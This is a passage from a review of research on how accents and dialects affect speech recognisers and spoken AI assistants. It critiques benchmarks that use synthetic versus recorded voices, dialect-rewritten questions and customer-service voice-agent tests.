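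Switching recognisers helped more. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-ASR had an average WER of 11.1 on whole recordings and produced 73.7% correct tool calls across all conditions, compared with 67.9% for the fine-tuned Nemotron. But Qwen3-ASR can't start transcribing until the recording ends, whereas Nemotron transcribes while the customer is still speaking.

Haq and colleagues take Nemotron's improvement as a sign that accent gaps come more from training data than from a recogniser's design. But the training recordings also contained financial vocabulary and telephone noise, and either could have lowered the WER without making the recogniser better with accents. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same queries in a single accent would show how much of the gain came from the variety of accents.

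## Can synthetic accents stand in for recorded speakers?

Synthetic accents are a cheap way to compare systems, but they are weak evidence that a system serves real speakers with different accents equally well. Speech synthesis software often softens an accent or replaces it with another, so a benchmark can show a small performance gap between accents just because its synthetic accents are mild.

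For SD-QA, Faisal and colleagues had to recruit and pay people in 24 places, and the Irish test set still had no men. With synthetic speech, the same male and female voices can read every question in every accent, word for word. It is also cheap. Chen and colleagues used it for most of VoiceBench because real recordings were too expensive. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) produced almost 71 hours of spoken questions for their benchmark BiasInEar. The speech and all their tests of Google's Gemini models cost less than $550 in total.

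### Stock voices, prompts and clones

The simplest way to produce a synthetic accent is to pick a ready-made voice that the supplier labels "Indian" or "Australian", as Chen and colleagues did with Google's software and the free program MeloTTS.

A newer method is to name the accent in a prompt. Wei and colleagues prompted Gemini's speech model to read each text in a given language with a British, Indian or other accent. How the accent sounds then depends on the model, which may produce a single stereotyped version. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that simplified synthetic accents may miss the diversity of real speakers.

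Voice-cloning software takes a short recording of a real person and a new text, and generates audio of the text in that person's voice. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) used recordings of three to seven seconds. A clip that short can't contain every sound of an accent, so the software has to fill in the rest from its training data. According to *Accent Vector* (2026), that data is mostly mainstream English.

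### Recorded and synthetic speech in VoiceBench

Chen and colleagues tested the same systems on SD-QA's recorded accents and on synthetic Australian, British, American and Indian ones. Indian English lowered scores in both tests, but less when the accent was synthetic. Chen and colleagues suggest the synthesis software made the speech closer to standard English.

The two tests also used different tasks. The synthetic voices read open-ended requests, and a judge graded the responses from 1 to 5, while SD-QA's questions have one right answer. A system can often respond usefully to an open-ended request after mishearing a word, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the smaller gap.

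CommonEval, VoiceBench's set of questions from Common Voice volunteers, allows a closer comparison because the recorded and synthetic versions used the same questions. All six systems scored higher with a synthetic voice. VITA gained about one point, and the others gained between 0.03 and 0.21. Only DiVA and LLaMA-Omni traded places in the ranking. But the synthetic version removed the volunteers' background noise and the effects of poor microphones along with their accents.

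In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) used 507 Turkish sentences from Common Voice to separate the effect of the voice from that of the recording conditions. Six recognisers had an average word error rate (WER) 5.7 points lower on a stock voice from the program XTTS than on the volunteers' own recordings. The researchers then gave the synthetic speech the background noise and sound quality of each original recording. The average size of the gap shrank from 5.8 points to 1.9, so most of it came from the recording conditions. But the result depends on the software. A stock voice from another program, Chatterbox, was already about as hard to recognise as real speech, and adding the recording conditions made it harder than real speech.

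Differences between text-to-speech programs can also be mistaken for effects of accent. On one set of VoiceBench requests, VITA scored 3.14 with MeloTTS and about 3.8 with Google's voices. A benchmark that used one program for its Indian voice and the other for its American voice could report a large accent gap caused mostly by the software.

### BiasInEar

Wei and colleagues started from 400 written multiple-choice questions, available in English, Chinese and Korean. A language model rewrote formulas and symbols as speakable words, such as "dihydrogen phosphate" for "H2PO4-". Gemini's speech model then read the questions in seven accents: American, British and Indian English, Beijing and north-eastern Mandarin, and the Korean of Seoul and of Jeolla in the south-west. Each accent had a male and a female voice, and each voice read every question twice, once with the options in the original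 order and once in reverse, for a total of 7 × 2 × 2 × 400 = 11,200 spoken questions.

The nine models tested come from the Gemini, Gemma, Voxtral and Phi families. The table shows the percentage of English questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly.

| Accent | Original order, male voice | Original order, female voice | Reversed, male voice | Reversed, female voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
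| American | 82.00 | 80.00 | 79.75 | 78.50 |
| British | 81.00 | 81.25 | 78.50 | 76.75 |
| Indian | 80.00 | 80.50 | 79.25 | 78.25 |

With the options in their original order, the three accents' averages were within one point of each other, a difference that could easily be chance with 400 questions. Reversing the options lowered the score for every voice, by 2.3 points on average.

The other models' results were similar. With the answer options in their original order, all nine scored higher with the American accent than with the Indian one, by 0.25 to 2.6 points averaged over the two voices. With the options reversed, three of the nine did better with the Indian accent. Gemini's largest accent gap was in Chinese, where it scored 3.25 points higher with the Beijing accent than with the north-eastern one when the options were reversed.

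Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, so Wei and colleagues also measured consistency. Their first measure is entropy:

H = −(sum over the four options of p × log₄ p)

Here p is the share of a question's versions in which the model chooses a given option. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it spreads its answers evenly over all four options. If it chooses A in three versions and B in one, the entropy is 0.41.

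The average pairwise entropy shift (APES) measures the effect of accent. It is calculated by finding the entropy separately for each accent and averaging the differences between pairs of accents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in English, APES was 0.060 for accent and 0.101 for option order. However, APES can be zero even when accent changes a model's answers. If a model always answers A to the American voices and always B to the Indian ones, the entropy is zero for both accents, so there is no difference for APES to measure.

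Fleiss' kappa (κ) can detect that kind of change, because it compares the answers themselves:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If answers match across accents 80% of the time and chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.6. The models' κ values for accent and gender were roughly 0.4 to 0.8, so some answers changed with the voice even though accuracy hardly changed. Accent may not have caused all of these changes. When Tuncer and colleagues generated the same cloned sentences twice with different random settings, the errors in the two versions correlated at only 0.69. BiasInEar has no second reading in the same voice and accent, so we can't tell how often its answers would have changed anyway.

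Wei and colleagues also report negative κ values for option order, which would mean less agreement than chance. These values are probably an artefact of comparing option letters instead of the options' content. A model that sticks to the same correct option has to switch from A to D when the order reverses, and the published entropies are hard to reconcile with Gemini's accuracy unless the calculation compared letters. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, and they show that option order mattered more than accent.

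### Robust models or mild accents?

The accent gap in BiasInEar is small, perhaps because Gemini and the other models have learned to handle all these accents, or because the speech software produced accents too weak to cause trouble. The multiple-choice format could also hide some of the gap, because lucky guesses narrow it and the options can help a model work out a misheard word.

The quality checks don't show which explanation is right. For 91% of the English clips, at least one of two recognisers produced an error-free transcript, which is consistent with both. Human raters then judged whether a sample of clips was correct and intelligible, but they didn't rate the accent, so an "Indian" clip that met both criteria would have received full marks even if it sounded American.

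Wei and colleagues also cloned one real speaker for each English accent with Chatterbox and repeated the test. APES for accent barely changed for four of the five models they retested, and fell from 0.125 to 0.027 for the fifth. They conclude that their findings don't depend on a particular synthetic voice. But the clones are synthetic too, and if cloning also weakens accents, both tests would miss the same gap.

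Some evidence suggests that synthetic speech can give realistic scores. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) compared synthetic speech with recordings by three people on 100 maths questions. GPT-4o's small audio model answered 95% correctly with the synthetic voice and 95.7% on average with the people. Qwen2-Audio scored 47% and 49%. The study leaves a wider range of accents to future work, so it is stronger evidence for synthetic speech in general than for synthetic accents.

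Full robustness is unlikely as a general explanation, because Ginjala and colleagues (2026) still found recorded Indian and African accents the hardest for all nine recognisers they tested, though Gemini 2.5 Flash may do better than those. Synthetic accents can also be hard to recognise, as Bao's Nigerian voice was for Whisper. But Whisper's WER stayed between 10.8 and 11.5 across the six cloned accents in *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of helpfulness. The difficulty of a synthetic accent seems to depend heavily on the software and the accent.

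### What listeners hear

Some commercial synthetic voices barely have the accent they are labelled with. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) played stock voices to people whose own accent matched the label. Only 12% of listeners thought ElevenLabs' Indian voices sounded Indian, 10% recognised its African voices as African, and nobody recognised the Australian ones. Most heard an American or British accent instead. Agreement was much higher for Speechify, a rival service, at 67% for Indian voices and 81% for Australian. These voices date from 2024, but a benchmark that relied on labels like ElevenLabs' would mostly have compared one set of American-sounding voices with another.

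Voice clones keep more of the accent, though often not enough for people who know it well. Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of two Scots and two Australians in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*. Listeners from each speaker's region compared the clone with the speaker's own recording of the same sentence and rated how similar the accents were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Speaker | F5-TTS | MaskGCT |
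|---|---|---|
| Australian woman | 3.14 | 2.94 |
| Australian man | 2.81 | 3.16 |
| Scottish woman | 1.98 | 2.54 |
| Scottish man | 2.06 | 2.48 |

Huang and colleagues got much higher ratings for ten English accents. MaskGCT scored 4.48 and Chatterbox 4.09, compared with 4.68 for real recordings. However, 19 of their 25 listeners were American, and may not notice a wrong vowel in a cloned Scottish accent. The listeners also compared different sentences, which makes small differences in pronunciation harder to hear.

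A low similarity rating shows that the accent changed, but it could have become stronger or turned into a different one. In Michel and colleagues' interviews, 26 people heard clones of their own voices. Six found the ElevenLabs version exaggerated or artificial, and eight said Speechify had neutralised their accent.

Better evidence that cloning softens accents comes from Mandarin. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers with heavy regional accents and 20 with a standard accent. The 67 listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for the accented speakers. They also thought the accented speakers' clones sounded less like the original person. One would expect both results if cloning weakens an accent. However,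 the two groups' recordings came from different collections, so differences in speaking style or sound quality may have contributed.

Mild accents are probably at least part of the reason BiasInEar's gaps are small. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these studies rated the accents that Gemini's speech model produced.

### How to find out

The most direct test would clone the voices of SD-QA's speakers, synthesize the questions each speaker recorded, and play both versions to the same models. If a model scored eight points lower for Nigerians than for Australians on the recordings but only two points lower on the clones, the clones would understate the gap by six points. If the gap were close to zero in both versions, the model would be robust to these speakers' accents. The clones would also need to match the noise and sound quality of the original recordings, since cleaner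 audio could be mistaken for a milder accent.

The Turkish study shows that synthetic voices can closely resemble real speakers and still give a poor estimate of a recogniser's WER. Tuncer and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate WER as accurately as each synthetic test set. With six recognisers, the 507 sentences in XTTS's stock voice matched only nine real recordings. The best set, which combined Chatterbox clones with the original recording conditions, matched 122, with a 95% interval from 49 to 239. A third program, VoxCPM2, produced the clones closest to the real speakers and best predicted which sentences would be hard. But WER was 10.2 points lower on its clones than on the recordings, so that set matched only three. The study did not compare accents, and cloning might distort some accents more than others.

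Listeners could also directly rate how strong each accent is. They should come from the region and know which accent to expect. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) found that people tend to hear accented speech as less natural, even when it closely follows a real speaker. Discarding clips that sound unnatural may therefore remove the strongest accents from a benchmark.

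Another option is to vary the strength of the accent, which the method in *Accent Vector* allows. A test that used just a mild Indian accent would miss a drop in a model's accuracy that appears only when the accent is stronger. Listeners would still need to confirm that the strongest setting sounds like a real person from India and not a caricature.

A model could also have an advantage on SD-QA's recordings that it lacks on clones, because the recordings have been public since 2021. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that some recognisers treat the recordings of a well-known test set differently from other speech. Where the official transcript of a parliamentary speech differs from what the speaker said, these recognisers tend to reproduce the official version, but they transcribe the words as spoken when an unfamiliar voice says them. A similar effect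 on SD-QA could hide part of the accent gap in the recordings. New recordings from a few people in each place would avoid this, and the same people could provide the voices for the clones.

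## What changes with dialect wording and with other languages?

Most of the accent comparisons so far used human or synthetic speakers saying standard sentences, so we can learn a good deal about accent from them but little about dialect. People who word a question themselves also use regional words and grammar, switch between languages and ask about the places where they live. A system can transcribe all of that correctly and still give a worse answer, and the cause is then much harder to find.

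### What a standard sentence leaves out

The meaning of a request can depend on one regional word. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) imagine customers asking about a late parcel. An Indian customer asks the company to "prepone the delivery", meaning to bring it forward, and a customer from northern England reports that "summat were up wi' the courier". A recogniser that turned "prepone" into "postpone" would reverse the Indian customer's request. A benchmark in which everyone reads "bring forward" from a screen can't reveal that error.

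Many people also mix languages. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) gives the example "Kahan milta hai tasty food?", which starts with the Hindi for "where can I get" and ends in English. A recogniser that expects English might transcribe "tasty food" correctly but miss the Hindi words that make it a question. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five recognisers on 61 hours of everyday speech that mixes English with 16 African languages and varieties. The best had an average word error rate (WER) of 35.9%, and none got below 24% on any language. Everyday recordings are difficult for other reasons too, so the mixing may not explain all of these errors. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), which tested mixed English and Yoruba, found that errors cluster at the points where speakers change language, and that an overall WER hides this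 pattern.

Questions that depend on the speaker's country raise a different problem. One question in VākQA, the Telugu quiz set, asks for "our country's first satellite". Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named India's Aryabhata when Akkiraju and colleagues asked in Telugu, but answered "Sputnik" when they asked in English, which gives no hint of the country. A benchmark with parallel recordings from several countries has to leave such questions out, because the correct answer would change from one speaker to the next. Questions about Dallas can be used with every speaker, but they are unlikely to interest many people in Nairobi.

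The combined effect can be large in Arabic. WERs for SD-QA's seven Arabic varieties were within three points of each other on the development set, but the speakers had read each question in Modern Standard Arabic just before rephrasing it. *Arab Voices* (2026) tested 14 recognisers on a wider range of Arabic speech. The one that did best on Modern Standard Arabic had a WER of 10.2 there, 34.8 on Egyptian and 95.2 on the Arabic of northern Iraq. Unfamiliar words, sounds and recording conditions could all contribute. Spelling could too, because WER counts an error when a recogniser and a human transcriber spell the same dialect word differently. Alam, Chowdhury and Prince (2026), in *Multilingual and Multimodal LLMs in the Wild*, list differing spelling conventions among the difficulties of working with dialect data.

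### Dialect wording without sound

Typing the questions removes pronunciation and leaves only the wording. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite three sets of questions with grammar rules from six dialects: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English. For example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying" in African American English. The answer options stayed in standard English.

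Singaporean English generally lowered accuracy most. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in standard American English and then in the Singaporean version.

| Question set | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, questions from Google users | 71.3 → 66.5 | 85.4 → 79.8 | 87.7 → 84.6 |
| SciQ, science exams | 94.3 → 91.7 | 96.6 → 94.7 | 97.7 → 96.1 |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 34.1 → 34.1 | 61.3 → 58.5 | 71.5 → 68.7 |

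Pan and colleagues also report losses of up to about 20 points, but only on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. This measure exaggerates the harm, because any change of wording makes a guessing model lose some correct answers and gain others, and only the losses are counted. Gemma lost 21.6 points on MMLU by this measure, although its overall accuracy was the same in both versions and not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

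The plain accuracy figures can be misleading too. GPT-4o mini scored 6.1 points lower on MMLU in Chicano English, but that score covers only the 6,772 questions that the program changed, while the standard score covers all 11,672. The model scored 65.4% on the changed questions and kept 95.2% of its correct answers after the rewriting, so its accuracy on the same questions in standard English was at most 65.4 / 0.952, or 68.7%. The new wording therefore lowered its accuracy by at most 3.3 points. The rest of the difference arose because the changed questions were harder to begin with.

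A few grammar rules caused much of the loss. Pan and colleagues looked closely at three: using "it" in place of "there" ("It's a lake in the park"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun ("She a doctor"), and using "y'all". On the questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the dialect's total loss, and for 64 to 85% in the American dialects. Dropping "the" rarely mattered. Developers could perhaps recover much of the loss by training on a few constructions.

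Models may score differently on dialect text written by people than on text converted by Multi-VALUE. The program changes grammar but not vocabulary, and it applies rare rules more often than speakers do, which should overstate the loss. But Pan and colleagues cite research in which African American English written by people lowered scores more than the program's version did. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) avoids the artificial grammar by using human translations of 3,000 questions into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. The scores of 19 fairly small models varied substantially between these dialects.

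*DialectLLM* (2026) found that even leading models of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1, struggled to identify English dialects in writing. A reader can understand "prepone" without knowing where the writer lives, so, contrary to the paper's argument, a model that can't tell Nigerian from Philippine English may still reliably understand the user's request. Accuracy on the same questions asked in two wordings is better evidence of understanding.

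Training on dialect text can narrow the gap between a model's scores on standard and dialect English, though not always by raising the dialect score. Painter and colleagues trained three small models on text from 18 varieties of English and then on ordinary instructions. Before this training, the models scored 10 to 12 points lower on a set of language tasks when the text had African American English grammar. Afterwards, Qwen's score on the dialect version rose from 56.1 to 65.6 and its gap disappeared. Gemma's gap shrank from 10 points to about 7, but only because its standard score fell by 12 points while its dialect score fell by 9.

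### Japanese dialects in text and speech

Mizumoto and colleagues tested text and speech versions of the same language models on 20 Japanese dialects, so the effect of wording can be compared with and without sound. The models had to translate each sentence into English. This is harder to do without understanding than conversation, where a model can answer "I ate xxx today" with "Was it good?" whatever xxx is. A translation has to contain the right word. For example, speakers of the Tsugaru dialect say "taigi" where standard Japanese has "mendokusai", and the model has to produce "annoying".

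The recordings come from an existing collection. Each speaker received one of two sets of standard Japanese sentences and said them in their own dialect. Most dialects have 150 to 250 recordings, apparently from a single speaker per dialect. The collection has no recordings in standard Japanese, so Mizumoto and colleagues generated them with text-to-speech software. They used GPT-4o's translations of the standard sentences as gold answers.

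The speech models connect Whisper's encoder to four existing language models through an adapter, and at first only the adapter was trained. Robustness is the score on dialect input divided by the score on standard input. The table shows robustness calculated with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Language model | Set 1, text | Set 1, speech | Set 2, text | Set 2, speech |
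|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.839 | 0.698 | 0.725 | 0.640 |
| LLM-jp | 0.857 | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.779 |
| Sarashina | 0.840 | 0.757 | 0.810 | 0.726 |
| Swallow | 0.845 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Dialect lowered every model's score in both text and speech, usually more in speech. Across individual dialects and models, robustness in text correlated with robustness in speech at 0.848 under BLEU and 0.910 under BLEURT, which measures similarity in meaning. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that a text model's robustness strongly predicts that of the speech model built on it.

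The correlation may reflect differences between the dialects more than differences between the models. Tsugaru has many words that standard Japanese lacks, so it is hard for every model in both text and speech, and a few such dialects are enough to produce a high correlation. The evidence is weaker for choosing between language models. On the second set of sentences, Sarashina was the most robust in text and LLM-jp in speech. Llama, which was trained mainly on English, was the least robust in all four columns, so knowledge of Japanese probably helps. In the Korean cascade study, a stronger language model could do little about noise, but a model can fail to understand a dialect word that is clearly audible if the word was not in its training data.

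The ratio also makes weak models look better than they are. LLM-jp has the highest robustness in speech, but its BLEU score on spoken dialect in the second set was 0.159, the lowest of the four models. Swallow scored 0.223, so a dialect speaker would be better off with it despite its lower ratio.

It is hard to tell how much of the extra loss in speech comes from dialect pronunciation. Mizumoto and colleagues suspect that intonation contributes, but people recorded the dialect sentences while a synthetic voice read the standard ones, so recording quality could have widened the gap. For some dialects, the speech models did markedly better than on standard Japanese, which the researchers attribute to the synthetic voice.

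Mizumoto and colleagues then added dialect recordings to the training data. They trained on one set of sentences and tested on the other, so the training data usually did not include the dialect being tested. Robustness still rose for most dialects, which suggests that training on some dialects helps with others. However, scores on standard Japanese moved by up to 0.02 in either direction, and a lower standard score raises the robustness ratio without helping dialect speakers.

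Fine-tuning Whisper's encoder as well brought a further gain for most dialects, and a large one for Tsugaru. This is better evidence of the encoder's importance than VITA's poor results in VoiceBench, because the language model stayed the same. But the models with a tuned encoder trained for twice as many steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

### Newer spoken datasets

Several newer datasets cover more languages than SD-QA or let people speak more freely. *SpokenNativQA* (Alam, Hasan and Chowdhury, 2025) presents recordings of everyday questions in Arabic and English. *EverydayMMQA* (Alam, Shahroor and colleagues, 2025) introduces OASIS, a set of questions about pictures from 18 Arab countries. *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026) introduces HealthDial, a collection of health conversations. The table compares these datasets with VākQA and MultiSpeech-Bench, the 23-language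 test by Ogunremi and colleagues.

| Dataset | Languages of the speech | Voices | Wording | Main scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpokenNativQA | Arabic, English | 12 people in Arabic, 11 in English | real users' questions, read aloud | similarity to the gold answer |
| OASIS | English, Modern Standard Arabic | mostly synthetic, plus 26 people | written by language models | LLM judge and accuracy |
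| HealthDial | Arabic, Chinese, English, Spanish | 93 people | speakers' own, from prompts | WER and finding the right source text |
| VākQA | Telugu | YouTube quiz videos | original spoken questions | LLM judge |
| MultiSpeech-Bench | 23 languages | synthetic | translated from English, corrected by people | LLM judge choosing between two answers |

None of the five reports spoken results by dialect.

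SpokenNativQA describes its roughly 33,000 questions and answers as "naturally spoken". Real users asked the questions, but the speakers who recorded them read from a screen. There are about 3,300 different questions, nearly all recorded by ten people each. In English, GPT-4o's similarity score fell from 0.641 with the written questions to 0.608 with Whisper's transcripts. In Arabic, it fell only from 0.545 to 0.542 with Google's recogniser for Qatar. The English speakers were using a second language and the Arabic speakers their first, so the difference may have little to do with the languages themselves. A similarity score can also stay high when a fluent answer contains the wrong fact.

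Microsoft's recogniser wrote the English words of one question, "What is Doha known for food?", in Arabic letters, and GPT-4o replied that the text wasn't in English. The researchers scored one randomly chosen recording of each question. Scoring all ten would show how much the answers depend on the speaker. SD-QA can't be used to measure this because it has only one recording of each question per variety. If the speakers' home regions were added, scoring all ten could also show differences between dialects.

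OASIS has scores by dialect, but only for typed questions. Its 3.7 million spoken questions are in English and Modern Standard Arabic, because the researchers found no reliable speech synthesis for Arabic dialects. The 2026 tutorial by Alam, Chowdhury and Prince says the spoken questions include dialect pronunciation and language switching, which is hard to reconcile with the more detailed account in *EverydayMMQA*. The main result is that models do worse when they hear a question instead of reading it, but recover most of that loss when they are shown the picture.

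On typed multiple-choice questions without the picture, GPT-4.1 was right 75% of the time in Modern Standard Arabic, 71% in Levantine and 61% in Egyptian. With the picture, it scored 96%, 92% and 81%. Faulty questions are a likelier explanation for the lower Egyptian scores than the researchers' suspicion that models have trouble producing Egyptian Arabic, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored exactly 92% in Levantine and 81% in Egyptian. GPT-4.1 had translated the questions into the dialects, and mistranslated options would lower every model's score equally.

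HealthDial comes closest to spontaneous speech because its speakers saw a prompt describing what to say next and put it in their own words. Their English turns averaged 36 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 19 in versions written by a language model, so written questions may be shorter than what people would say aloud. Whisper's word error rate was 2 to 3% in Spanish and English and 23 to 24% in Arabic and Chinese. Given the conversation as text, the best search system found 76% of the relevant passages in English and 66% in Arabic.

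The speakers made HealthDial's reference transcripts by correcting Whisper's output, which favours Whisper in any comparison with other systems. They missed its mistakes most often in dialect speech, so the WER for dialect speakers is probably too low. HealthDial includes each speaker's region and first language, so other researchers could calculate scores by dialect, but they would be comparing people who had different conversations.

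In VākQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.63 out of 5 on written Telugu questions and 3.28 on the recordings. Speech made the answer worse for 21% of the questions and better for 13%. Asked aloud for the state fruit of Telangana, Gemini named a festival, Bathukamma, instead of the mango, probably because the Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike. Machine translation of the written questions into English did more harm than speech, lowering the score on questions about culture from 3.76 to 2.42.

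MultiSpeech-Bench shows why translated and synthetic data need checking. People had to correct 72% of the translations. When native speakers rated how much they understood of a sample of the synthetic speech, the average was 4.9 out of 5 for Spanish but 2.4 for Hebrew, so a poor result in Hebrew could be due to bad audio. The benchmark's main finding was that a cascade beat the openly available speech models but lost to most commercial ones. That finding also depends on the judge, which agreed with people on only 52% of the comparisons for one commercial model, GPT-Audio, although people often disagreed with one another on those comparisons too.

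*Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026) compared written instructions with human recordings in 11 languages and five styles. Here too, models generally did better with the written instructions, particularly in languages with little training data. The difference disappeared only in tasks where the model had to reply in speech.

### Natural wording or parallel recordings?

Suppose a Kenyan and an Australian each ask about the population of Dallas in their own words, and the system answers only the Australian. The cause could be the Kenyan's accent or her wording, as with SD-QA's rephrased Arabic questions, and she may have asked for something slightly different. If each asks about their own city instead, the system may have less information about hers. Having both read the same sentence avoids these problems, but it also removes differences in wording, which are much of what makes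 a dialect.

A benchmark could keep both kinds of evidence by recording the same people twice:

1. Each speaker sees a picture or a short description of what to find out, and asks for it in their own words.
2. The speaker then reads the standard question aloud. This comes second so that the standard text can't influence the free wording.
3. Someone from the region transcribes the free question exactly, and another person checks that the gold answer still fits.
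4. The system answers both questions in writing and in speech.

Invented scores for one variety could look like this:

| | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 80 | 74 |
| Speaker's own wording | 76 | 62 |

Dialect wording alone lowers this system's score on text from 80 to 76. Switching from text to speech lowers the score by six points for the standard sentence, to 74, and by 14 for the speaker's own wording, to 62. The extra eight points could arise because dialect words are harder to recognise, or because people speak faster and hesitate more when they aren't reading. Asking the speakers to read transcripts of their own questions aloud would separate the two effects. If the score were then 68, dialect words would account for two of the eight points and spontaneous speech for the other six. Repeating the test with other varieties would show which of these losses vary between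 them.

Local questions need a separate part of the benchmark, in which people from each place write their own. The raw scores wouldn't be comparable between places, but the drops from written to spoken questions would be more comparable. If a system scores 80 on the Australians' written questions and 76 on their recordings, and 60 and 51 on the Nigerians', its score drops four points with speech for the Australians and nine for the Nigerians. The 20-point difference on the written questions reflects what the system knows and how hard the questions are. Some of the Nigerians' nine-point drop may still come from local names that a recogniser would get wrong in any accent. To measure this, some of the Australians could read the Nigerian questions, and some of the Nigerians the Australian ones.

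## What do accent gaps mean for the people who use these systems?

Suppose an assistant answers 80% of a set of questions correctly for Australian speakers and 75% for Nigerian speakers. This shows that it is less accurate for the Nigerians tested. That it serves Nigerians worse and that it treats them unfairly are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence, though people often infer them from the accuracy gap.

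| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system is less accurate for a group | Answers to the same questions from enough speakers of each group, with a grader that treats both alike |
| It serves the group worse | What people got in the end: whether they finished what they set out to do, how often they had to repeat themselves, and whether they noticed wrong answers |
| It treats the group unfairly | A standard of fairness, and facts such as what is at stake, whether the developer could have avoided the gap, and whether people have another way to get help |

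Faisal and colleagues assume that an answer's F1 score measures how much it benefits the user, so a wrong answer counts as no benefit but never as harm. Someone who asks when a pharmacy closes, hears the wrong time and drives there for nothing is worse off than someone who gets no answer, but the formula scores both cases as zero.

Whether an accent gap is unfair also depends on where the system is used. A five-point gap matters less in a quiz game than on a phone line that is the only way to block a stolen bank card.

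### Accents in customer-service calls

Tests that require a system to complete a task come closer to measuring service. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an item or changing a flight. A language model played the customer, and speech software spoke its lines. An agent passed a task only if the company's database ended in the correct state.

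The agents completed 31 to 51% of the tasks with American voices and no background noise or interruptions. They completed 26 to 38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions combined. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%.

To separate the causes, Ray and colleagues repeated the 114 retail tasks with one difficulty added at a time. The "turn-taking" difficulty covers interruptions, coughs, "mm-hmm" and remarks to someone else in the room.

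| Retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but only because of xAI's agent, which lost 18 points, or 38% of its clean-speech performance. Google's agent lost one point, a single task out of 114. Turn-taking lowered the scores of Google's and OpenAI's agents more than accents did. Without xAI, the average loss is about 6 points for accents and 13 for turn-taking.

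xAI's agent completed 30% of the tasks with accents alone, but 39% when there was also background noise and the callers tended to interrupt. Ray and colleagues suggest that the other difficulties partly compensated for the accents. Chance seems at least as likely, because an agent can handle the same call differently each time. They ran the retail tasks twice, and their pooled figures imply that OpenAI's agent completed 71% of the clean-speech tasks in one run and 64% in the other. The 18-point loss for xAI is much larger than that 7-point difference, but the 11-point loss for OpenAI is less certain. The significance tests in the paper compare clean speech with all the difficulties combined, not with accents alone.

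The callers were synthetic, and their accents were not the only thing that changed. In the clean condition, the voices were those of a calm man from the American Midwest and an impatient suburban woman. The voices in the accent condition were those of:

- an American-sounding woman in her eighties
- a man from Dhaka who sounds far away from the phone
- a cheerful, distracted woman from Sichuan
- a hurried Senegalese man with a French accent
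- a slightly annoyed woman from Maharashtra, with faint room noise behind her

Age, mood, pace and sound quality all changed along with the accent. The published figures also combine the five voices, so one of them could account for much of xAI's loss. Ray and colleagues call the accent results "indicative rather than definitive".

In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) criticise τ-Voice for mixing accent with personality. They tested 12 voice systems on simulated service calls and repeated 90 of the calls with a French-accented voice. With the accent, the task completion rate of the seven cascades fell by an average of 10 percentage points, and the worst fell by 17. None of the three speech language models that reply directly in speech became significantly less accurate. These included OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, which lost 11 points in τ-Voice.

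The results may differ because τ-Voice included South Asian and Chinese accents. But *EVA-Bench* has a similar weakness, because its French accent came from one voice that also differed from the standard voice in other ways. Neither test supports a general claim that an agent "handles accents".

Newer agents have also outperformed those tested in τ-Voice. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports on its page *𝜏-voice* that the best overall score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI released an agent that reasons before it acts. The news article *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured the same agent at only 52.1%. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the newer agent still has trouble with accents.

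Still newer agents, including Gemini 4 Live and Grok Voice 3.0, now appear in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which uses a second version of τ-Voice. According to its Japanese methodology page, *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the simulated caller in this version has one of two voices. The first version had seven. The new scores therefore can't show how well an agent handles a range of accents.

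### Equal transcripts, thinner advice

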